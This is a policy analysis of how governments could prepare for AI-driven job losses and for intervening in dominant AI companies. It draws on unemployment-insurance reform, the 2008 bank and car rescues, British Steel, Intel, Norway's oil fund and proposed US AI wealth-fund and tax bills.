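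Efforts to stop fraud then hurt honest claimants. At the end of 2020 California suspended payments on about 1.1 million claims to check them, and the state's legislative analyst later reported that more than half were genuine. Honest people went without money while newspapers reported claims filed in prisoners' names, so the state seemed both careless and harsh.

A plan for legitimacy should therefore cover delivery. Brookings argues that people experience delivery failures directly, and that these failures feed grievance and mistrust, just when people who have lost their jobs need to trust the ministry more. A ministry should verify identities through records it already holds, pay a first instalment after a light check, and finish checking before the second. If it must stop a payment, it should give the claimant a named contact and a deadline for the decision.

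### Measures to pass now

AI Frontiers suggests that competing forecasts of AI's effects describe successive stages of one transition, starting with a faster version of past automation. A ministry can therefore begin with measures that suit the first stage and are useful even if the later ones never come. The stages may overlap, with call centres years ahead of hospitals, so the ministry can't wait for one stage to finish before preparing for the next.

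Repairing the payment system comes first because it takes longest. The US already has a bipartisan draft that Congress never passed. The Senate Finance Committee's *Wyden, Crapo Lead Introduction of Bipartisan Bill to Improve Unemployment Insurance* (2024) announced the bill, which addresses fraud and administration. The committee's senior Democrat and Republican introduced it with ten cosponsors.

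Senator Wyden's newer bill goes further. Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, reports that it would cover more workers and create an allowance for people outside ordinary unemployment insurance, such as gig workers. Benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5 per cent, which would not happen until month 14 on the eighteen-month path. The bill, the *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would also have the federal government fully fund extended benefits, removing the states' financial reason for keeping the weaker trigger.

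The bill would set a minimum of 26 weeks of benefits in every state, but states could wait until January 2028 to comply, more than 14 months after the bill was introduced, so even a simple improvement needs an early start. Blake thought the bill was unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled the Senate. The new Democratic Congress may be more receptive, but the president can still veto the bill, so the government's best chance is to pass the administrative repairs separately and soon.

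The public would probably support this in principle. In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, nearly 80 per cent of Americans called protecting workers in the age of AI extremely or very important. The question didn't mention a cost, so the ministry should ask again with the $1,430 included.

Better data would also help governments prepare. Four senators, two from each party, have proposed improving federal tracking of layoffs in which AI is a substantial factor. Anthropic suggests creating a small government unit to follow AI's effects sector by sector and test whether institutions could cope. The unit should report on hiring as well as layoffs.

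### Measures to draft and keep on standby

The standby group includes longer benefits, relief for basic needs, subsidies for firms that cut hours instead of staff, and brakes for particular industries. The ministry should test the payment software for each with fictional claimants, including a freelancer with five clients and a graduate with no earnings.

A tax on AI companies should be ready too, with its full schedule of rates, so that companies can't say the government invented it in a panic. Such a tax already has organised support. The Office of Sen. Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) collects endorsements for a bill that would make the industry pay for training and stronger support for displaced workers. The endorsements come from the Teamsters union, a teachers' union and a former head of the agency that publishes the jobs figures. A ministry would also need to consult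 the companies that would pay the tax and publish their responses.

Any rule that slows automation to protect an occupation needs an expiry date in the draft, perhaps after 12 months, with a vote before any renewal. Otherwise people in each protected occupation will lobby to keep their rule after the emergency.

### Questions to debate openly

Nobody has a settled answer to permanent mass unemployment. Monroe (2026), in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, argues that sweeping displacement would need other policies. A ministry that announced a complete solution would lose credibility when it had to change it. It can instead publish the choices and their costs:

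- How long should benefits follow a person's old wage before everyone receives the same amount? A quick change saves money but hits laid-off professionals hardest.
- Should the main support be an income, a guaranteed job or a share of capital? Polls so far favour jobs.
- Which taxes should replace those on wages if wages shrink? A tax on consumption would raise more than a levy on AI companies, but recipients of support would pay it too.
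- Should the government slow automation across the whole economy, and accept higher prices as the cost?

A citizens' assembly with independent costings suits these questions because most households would bear the cost. The assembly should report before an election so that parties have to respond in their manifestos.

The work for all three groups can overlap:

| Months from the start | The ministry's work | Whose agreement it needs |
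|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | Publish the costs; test the claims system at five times its normal load | Independent auditors |
| 3 to 12 | Pass repairs, minimum benefits and wider coverage | Legislators from both main parties |
| 3 to 24 | Build and test the new payment software | State or local benefit offices |
| 6 to 18 | Draft the standby laws | Main parties, on the source of the money |
| 12 to 24 | Hold the assembly and publish its report | The wider public, through manifestos or a vote |
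| Every year after | Rehearse payments; repeat the polls with costs included | Auditors and opposition parties |

### How to tell that the plan is failing

The earliest warning may come from people who leave the labour market, because the unemployment rate doesn't count them. The US rate fell to 4.0 per cent in November 2026 because workers left the labour market, which shrank by 1 million over the year (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). If all of them had stayed and failed to find work, the rate would have been about 4.6 per cent. Retirement and low immigration probably explain part of the fall, and one economist quoted by Rainey called the jobs report "awesomely strong". But if employment keeps falling as a share of the working-age population without setting off the unemployment trigger, the ministry needs to add an employment trigger.

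Ministers can test how quickly they can pay benefits against an existing US standard, which expects states to make 87 per cent of first payments within two or three weeks. If a rehearsal falls short of that, they should fix the system before promising larger benefits. They should also worry if benefits still reach only three in ten jobless people a year after the law changes, or if most of the claims stopped for suspected fraud turn out to be genuine.

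Political failure is harder to measure, but the ministry can look for it among the people who would pay. Support from likely recipients means little if most other people turn against the measure once they see its cost. A promise of repeal from the main opposition party is a worse sign, because it gives claimants reason to doubt that the payments will last and employers reason to delay preparing for the tax. In either case, the ministry should reopen talks about who pays before it spends more on publicity.

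It is also a failure if legislators renew a temporary payment a second time without debating a permanent scheme, even if everyone receives the money on time. By then many recipients will have been out of work for a year or more, and the government will be making the largest decision in the plan by default.

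## Preparing to intervene in dominant AI companies

Millions of taxpayers each pay a little to support the unemployed, but the owners of a few firms bear most of the cost of an intervention in dominant AI companies. A ministry therefore has to prepare differently for such an intervention.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in 1980 that a measure is unusually hard to pass when its costs fall on a few and its benefits spread over many, because those few have a strong reason to organise and each beneficiary gains too little to do the same. Garekar (*AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America*, June 2026) reported the same imbalance in AI, where job losses are scattered and technology companies are major political donors. Senator Bernie Sanders has said that the companies' ability to spend against their opponents in elections hinders his talks with their executives.

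The harm from a dominant AI company is also harder to see than the harm from layoffs. Laid-off workers know they have lost their jobs, but people who use a dominant company's cheap chatbot see no immediate harm. The damage may be a rival that never started, a price rise years later, or a government too dependent on a supplier to risk offending it. Only some of this will show up in statistics, so there is no equivalent of the unemployment rate to trigger intervention.

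Opponents can also appeal to principles that many voters share, such as the constitutional rule that the US government may not take private property without just compensation. The companies are paying for a construction boom, and AI investment in the United States is on track to reach nearly $600 billion in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). If intervention frightened investors, the country could lose construction jobs during a slump.

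### Bank and car rescues

In September 2008, days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the US Treasury asked Congress for $700 billion to buy bad assets from banks. Its first draft was three pages long and barred courts from reviewing the Treasury's decisions. Congressional leaders added oversight and limits on executive pay, but on 29 September the House of Representatives rejected the bill 228 to 205. The Dow Jones share index fell 7 per cent that day. The Senate then added tax breaks and a higher limit on insured bank deposits, and on 3 October the House passed the bill 263 to 171.

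The public had no settled view of the plan. In a Pew Research Center poll that September, 57 per cent thought it was right for the government to be "investing billions" to keep markets secure. But in a Los Angeles Times/Bloomberg poll, 55 per cent said it was not the government's job to rescue private firms with taxpayers' dollars.

Public opposition to the bank rescue grew afterwards. In March 2009 the insurer AIG, which the government had also rescued, paid $165 million in bonuses. The House voted for a 90 per cent tax on such payments, but the bill went no further. In 2012 Pew found that 52 per cent of Americans thought the bank loans had been wrong and 39 per cent thought they had been right, although the Treasury had by then recovered more from the banks than it had put into them.

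The car rescue began with less support. The Senate blocked a rescue bill in December 2008, so President George W. Bush lent General Motors and Chrysler money from the bank bailout fund. President Obama's officials rejected the companies' first recovery plans, forced out GM's chief executive and put both firms through bankruptcy. Shareholders lost almost everything, workers gave up pay and benefits, and the government ended up with about 61 per cent of GM. In October 2009, 54 per cent of Americans told Pew that the loans were mostly bad for the economy, but by early 2012, 56 per cent thought they were mostly good.

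The car rescue became more popular than the bank rescue, even though the Treasury lost roughly $10 billion on the car companies and did not lose money on the banks. The comparison is imperfect because Pew asked different questions about the two, and GM's return to profit must have helped. But people could also see who had paid for the car rescue and that factories were still open, while the bankers appeared to have given up nothing. If an AI company needs rescuing, the public will probably care most about what its owners and managers lose, and a ministry can write those terms down before anybody asks for help.

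### British Steel and control without ownership

On Saturday 12 April 2025 the British government recalled Parliament from its Easter break to save the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe. Jingye, the Chinese owner of British Steel, had stopped ordering enough raw material to keep them running, and a blast furnace that goes cold is very hard to restart. About 2,700 jobs were at risk. Both Houses passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act that day, the Commons without a vote.

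The Act lets a minister take control of a steel company's assets if the company has stopped or may stop using them and the minister thinks continued use is in the public interest. Officials can enter the site, order materials and direct managers, who commit a crime if they disobey. Jingye kept its ownership. Other parties asked for an expiry date, but the government refused and promised regular reports to Parliament instead.

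Almost everyone already agreed on the aim. Both the unions and Reform UK, a right-wing party, wanted nationalisation. The harm was physical, there was a deadline for preventing it, and the main loser was a foreign company with little political support in Westminster. A domestic AI company with millions of satisfied customers would be in a stronger position to resist intervention.

Taking control of an AI company would also achieve less than taking control of the Scunthorpe steelworks, because the few hundred engineers who run an AI system could resign and find other work within a week, while the steelworkers had strong reasons to stay and keep the furnaces hot. A standby law for AI would need to cover access to the computing equipment, a copy of the model and temporary contracts for key staff. The obvious case for using it is when hospitals or benefit offices depend on the service of a failing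 company.

An American president could not improvise an intervention in a dominant AI company. In April 1952 Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled two months later that he needed authority from Congress. Legislators who think an emergency order might be necessary have to grant the powers in advance, much as they did for bank regulators.

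### Intel and a profit that nobody received

On 7 August 2025 President Trump demanded the resignation of Intel's chief executive. Two weeks later the company agreed to sell the government about 10 per cent of its shares, at $20.47 each, for $8.9 billion, most of it grants that Congress had approved but the government had not yet paid. Congress did not vote on the deal, under which the government took no board seat and promised to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

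The share price has since risen fourfold, according to PYMNTS, a payments news site, and the White House calls the stake a windfall for taxpayers. The government holds about 433 million shares, so its $8.9 billion would now be worth roughly $35 billion. The gain is about $100 per American adult, but no adult has received any of it. *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (Schena, 2026) counts 30 such deals since January 2025, worth $27 billion, and notes that income from the shares returns to the government with no set purpose. Any support for the deal therefore depends on headlines about the share price, which can become negative.

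Intel is also a weak precedent for AI companies because it was struggling and wanted the money, so it had a reason to sign. A government has much less to offer a company that private investors are eager to fund.

### Norway's rules for oil

Norway claimed the resources under its part of the North Sea for the state in 1963, before anyone had found oil there. The first big discovery came at the end of 1969. In June 1971, when production had barely begun, a parliamentary committee set out ten principles, which Norwegians later nicknamed the "ten oil commandments". They included national control of all operations, a state oil company, new industry on land and care for the environment. Parliament voted unanimously in 1972 to create the company, Statoil, and a separate directorate to regulate the industry.

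Norway settled early who owned the oil and who would oversee it, but worked out the details later and kept changing them. It left tax rates until it knew what the oil was worth, and added a special tax on oil profits in 1975, after prices had jumped. Parliament created the savings fund in 1990, and the government made the first deposit in 1996, 25 years after the principles were set out. The fund is now worth around $2 trillion.

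Critics reject the comparison with AI. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* quotes Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, who points out that Norway and Alaska saved revenue from resources their governments already owned or controlled. Sanders replies that AI companies built their systems from humanity's collective knowledge. This is a good moral argument for sharing the gains, but the state does not own that knowledge. Many of the books and images used to build the systems belong to particular authors, who could argue that any payment should go to them.

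Norway also acted before the companies were rich, and oil fields cannot move. It is mostly too late to act that early with the leading AI companies. A government still has more bargaining power where a company needs something from it, such as public land, a grid connection, a loan or a permit. It could announce now that every large data centre using public land will owe a share of its profits above a set level. Companies would then know the terms when they signed, which would make a claim of expropriation much harder to sustain.

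### Proposals on the table in December 2026

None of the American proposals had become law by early December. Bills still pending when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the new Democratic Congress.

| Proposal | What it would do | State of play |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders's public fund | Take half the stock of large AI companies | Bill introduced in June; needs reintroducing |
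| OpenAI's public wealth fund | Give every citizen a share in a diversified fund, perhaps seeded with 5 per cent of each leading AI company | Early talks reported in July |
| Government equity stakes | Negotiate voluntary stakes, company by company | White House had given no details by July |
| Special taxes | Tax AI revenue, computing or profits | Several bills and ideas; none passed |
| Breakup | Separate AI businesses from other businesses | Part of the Sanders bill |
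| Utility-style regulation | Control prices and guarantee access | No federal law treats AI models this way |

#### Half the stock

The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from data centres, AI computing equipment, advanced robots or large AI models. Each company would issue new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury held half the total. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100, so existing owners would keep their shares but their stake in the company would halve.

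Sanders describes this as a one-time tax, but the bill contains a second one. Whenever a company later issued shares, including to its own staff, it would have to issue the same number to the Treasury. Suppose a company worth $900 billion, owned half by the Treasury and half by private shareholders, sells $100 billion of new shares. The company is now worth $1 trillion, so the new investors need a tenth of it to get what they paid for. The Treasury gets another tenth, and the Treasury and the existing private owners split the remaining 80 per cent equally. The existing private owners' stake falls from $450 billion to $400 billion, so they would rather borrow the money or build less.

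This gives critics of the bill their best argument about investment. They also warn of capital flight. The bill would still tax a company that moved abroad if its management stayed in the United States or most of its shareholders remained the same. That would cover existing companies, but not a new one founded in London or Singapore. However, Trammell and Ho note that a state shareholder can vote its shares and collect dividends wherever a company moves, so capital flight is a bigger problem for an annual tax than for a stake the state already holds.

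Ordinary savers would bear some of the cost. Eight large technology companies account for more than 40 per cent of the S&P 500. If all of that value lay in AI businesses, someone with $100,000 in an index fund would lose about $20,000, and payments of $1,000 a year would take 20 years to make up the loss. The true loss would be smaller, because the bill would tax only the AI part of each company, but opponents will use the larger number, so supporters need their own estimate for a typical pension.

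Ma (2026) reported in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* that David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, used that phrase for the plan and warned against nationalisation. The Congressional Research Service says companies or shareholders might challenge the law as unconstitutional. A court case would also affect the plan's legitimacy, because the government could spend a year or more promising cheques while judges decided whether it could legally send them.

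#### Voluntary stakes

OpenAI's April policy paper left open how its fund would get its money. In July the *Financial Times* reported that the company had discussed giving the government 5 per cent of its shares if other leading developers did the same. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*, the stake in OpenAI would be worth $42.6 billion, and Google, Meta and Anthropic had not signalled that they would join. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake* reports that the plan could need an act of Congress.

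Trump's version would be a set of negotiated deals. Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of potential AI stakes* reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to put any shares into a kind of sovereign wealth fund, but that executives at Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic about the government taking stakes at all.

A company's consent removes the property-rights objection but raises the question of what the company gets in return. OpenAI's offer became public days after Washington delayed one of its models. *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (Axios, 2026) notes that a government with shares would have a vested interest when deciding whether to limit a release. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that the companies may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own lack of profits.

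In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief suggested that the government guarantee financing for AI infrastructure, then backed away after an outcry (Wheeler, 2025, *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure*). A government that owned shares in the company would find such a request harder to refuse.

#### The state as owner and regulator

Every kind of public stake raises the worry that the state would profit from firms it regulates. DeHaven notes that the government also buys from these companies, taxes and investigates them, and can prosecute or subsidise them. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that a 2 per cent stake in a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion, which gives the government a reason to help the company grow.

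The American Action Forum's *AI*, a critical paper from a centre-right think tank, adds that firms might choose AI suppliers for their political connections. It also warns that if the government has directors on every company's board, they could end up jointly managing the whole industry, when competition depends on the companies acting as rivals.

Supporters answer that private owners also have conflicts of interest, and that the public currently has no say. Half the votes would let the fund block any proposal that needs a majority. The Sanders bill also tries to protect competition by forbidding the fund to use its votes in ways that coordinate rival companies. But the same seven people would vote in every company and know each one's plans, so the ban would be hard to enforce.

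#### Taxes, breakups and utility rules

A special tax on AI companies would not require the government to own any part of them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a 3 per cent tax on revenue from AI models, Osmonbekov reports, and Senator Elizabeth Warren wants one based partly on the energy that data centres use. Unlike a windfall tax on profits, these would raise money even from companies that make a loss. According to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI*, US payroll taxes should raise $1.8 trillion in 2026 and corporate taxes $404 billion. If payroll revenue fell by a tenth, corporate tax revenue would have to rise by about 45 per cent to make up the loss.

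Britain has shown how to prepare a windfall tax. Before the 1997 election, Labour pledged a one-off levy on the water, electricity and other companies that the Conservatives had privatised, to pay for a programme for young unemployed people. The formula valued each company at nine times its average annual profit in the early years after privatisation, and the tax took 23 per cent of the amount by which this exceeded the sale price. It raised £5.2 billion. Voters had seen the pledge, and the formula was based on a complaint they could understand, that the state had sold the companies too cheaply. An AI tax needs an equally plain reason. Congress passed a US windfall tax on oil in 1980 that was forecast to raise $393 billion over the decade, but the oil price fell and the tax raised only about $80 billion before it was repealed. A government should therefore not promise permanent payments from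 a windfall tax.

Breaking up AI companies addresses concerns about their power more directly than giving people money does. The Sanders bill would make companies separate their AI businesses from their other businesses within 90 days, which looks unrealistic given that AT&T's breakup took a decade. Courts are also cautious about breakups. In September 2025 a federal judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI companies had begun to compete with its search engine.

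Under utility-style regulation, a company stays private but must serve everyone on published terms, and a commission limits what it can earn. The usual formula allows revenue equal to operating costs, depreciation and taxes, plus a set rate of return on the capital invested. OpenAI's comparison of access to AI with access to electricity supports the idea. But a company allowed to earn 9 per cent on its capital gains $0.9 billion a year in permitted profit from every extra $10 billion of data centres, even if they aren't needed. The commission would also have to set prices for models that rivals overtake within months. This approach suits computing infrastructure better than models, and would make sense only once competition had clearly failed.

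### What a share of the wealth would pay

A $1 trillion fund that pays out 4 per cent a year distributes $40 billion. Split among 265 million adults, that is $151 each per year, or less than $13 a month. The table applies the same 4 per cent to other amounts.

| Fund | Yearly payout | For each adult |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent of OpenAI, $42.6 billion | $1.7 billion | $6 |
| 5 per cent each of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX at mid-2026 valuations, about $140 billion | $5.6 billion | $21 |
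| $1 trillion | $40 billion | $151 |
| Sanders's estimate for his fund, $7 trillion | $280 billion | $1,057 |
| Enough to pay $1,000 a month, $79.5 trillion | $3.2 trillion | $12,000 |

The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* promises everyone, including children, more than $1,000 a year by paying out 5 per cent of the fund's value annually. The arithmetic is right if the fund has the cash. But under the bill, payments must not require selling shares. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from company dividends, and admitted that many AI firms are not yet profitable (Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026)). Many large technology companies pay small dividends or none. If dividends averaged 0.5 per cent of share value, $7 trillion would yield $35 billion a year,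 or about $100 a person. The fund could press for bigger dividends, but that would reduce the investment that is supposed to make the shares valuable.

Alaska's dividend is a misleading model for the same reason. Its $91 billion fund holds about $150,000 per recipient, and a national fund would need about $40 trillion to hold as much per adult.

If a $1 trillion fund grew by 3 per cent a year after payouts, its payments would take 64 years to reach $1,000 for each adult, or 20 years if it grew by 10 per cent. The payments would also shrink during any long fall in share prices, and recipients would have no way to insure against that.

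A government that sells a public stake as a replacement for wages will disappoint people within a year of the first payment. They may conclude that the companies gave up too little, or that shared wealth was a trick. The 69 per cent who backed a transfer of stock in June were not shown the $151 figure, and pollsters should ask again with it in the question.

The government could make the offer more honestly. It could spend the $40 billion on fewer people, such as the 9.4 million newly unemployed in the earlier example, who would get about $4,250 each. A fund that paid so few people would have fewer defenders, though. It could present the small universal payment as a first instalment and publish the growth it assumes. Or it could argue for the stake mainly on grounds of control and treat the money as a bonus. Altman's own 2021 plan, described in *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate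 over industry's economic benefits grows* (Diamant, 2026), would have had large companies contribute shares worth 2.5 per cent of their value every year, which would build up a fund without one very large transfer.

### What to settle in advance

Schena lists questions that any fund would face, such as who chooses the companies, where the money comes from and what happens if share prices fall. Legislators can answer most of these now, and can also settle most of the terms of a tax, a takeover or a breakup.

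Governments should settle the thresholds for intervention first, because companies will adapt to them. Under the Sanders bill, a company would owe nothing with $199 million in AI receipts but half its stock with $201 million. A promising firm would stop growing or sell itself to a larger company just before it reached the threshold. A rising scale would avoid this, with companies owing perhaps 1 per cent of their shares at the first level and more at each level after that. Emergency control needs a separate test, such as the likely loss of a service that public bodies cannot replace within a month. A breakup should require lasting market power, shown by evidence that the company has had a chance to dispute.

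Valuation determines both what the owners lose and what the public receives. Taking a percentage of shares avoids an initial argument over price, but the Sanders bill would base payouts on market value, and the Treasury could value unlisted companies using their latest private deal. Such deals can involve a few optimistic investors buying a tiny part of the company. Limiting payouts to cash the fund has received, averaged over several years, would be safer. If the government plans to buy shares or compensate owners, it should publish the valuation formula and name an independent valuer while the price is still hypothetical.

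The Sanders bill has useful governance rules. Commissioners could not own AI shares or come straight from an AI company, and they would publish their votes every quarter. No more than four of the seven could belong to one party. But congressional leaders from the majority would draw up all the lists of candidates, so a party that controlled both chambers would control the choice. Commissioners would have to promote worker welfare, safety, competition, the environment and solvency, but the bill doesn't rank these goals. It would let presidents dismiss commissioners only for misconduct or neglect, yet President Trump has removed members of other commissions with similar protection.

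Norway's division of tasks is a better starting point. One body should own the shares, another should decide whether a model is safe to release, and neither should depend on the fund's income for its budget. The law should also specify whether the state will be a passive investor, as at Intel, or vote its shares. People who want a say over AI will feel cheated if the state stays passive, and people who want a pension may be alarmed if it votes.

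Plans for intervention are most likely to leave out how it will end. The US government sold its last GM shares in December 2013, which helped show that it had meant its ownership to be temporary. Britain's steel law, by contrast, has no end date. An emergency power over an AI company should expire after six months unless legislators renew it, and a rescue should include a plan for selling the shares. A permanent fund instead needs protection against being wound down, such as a two-thirds vote before anyone can sell or spend its capital.

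The law must also cover a company that fails while the public owns part of it. The Sanders bill forbids using the fund for bailouts, but Congress could still find the money elsewhere, and in 2008 the House rejected a rescue and passed one four days later. Millions of people receiving dividends would add to the pressure for a bailout. Legislators can reduce that pressure by deciding beforehand which services must continue and who would run them, and by establishing that shareholders, including the public fund, would bear the first losses.
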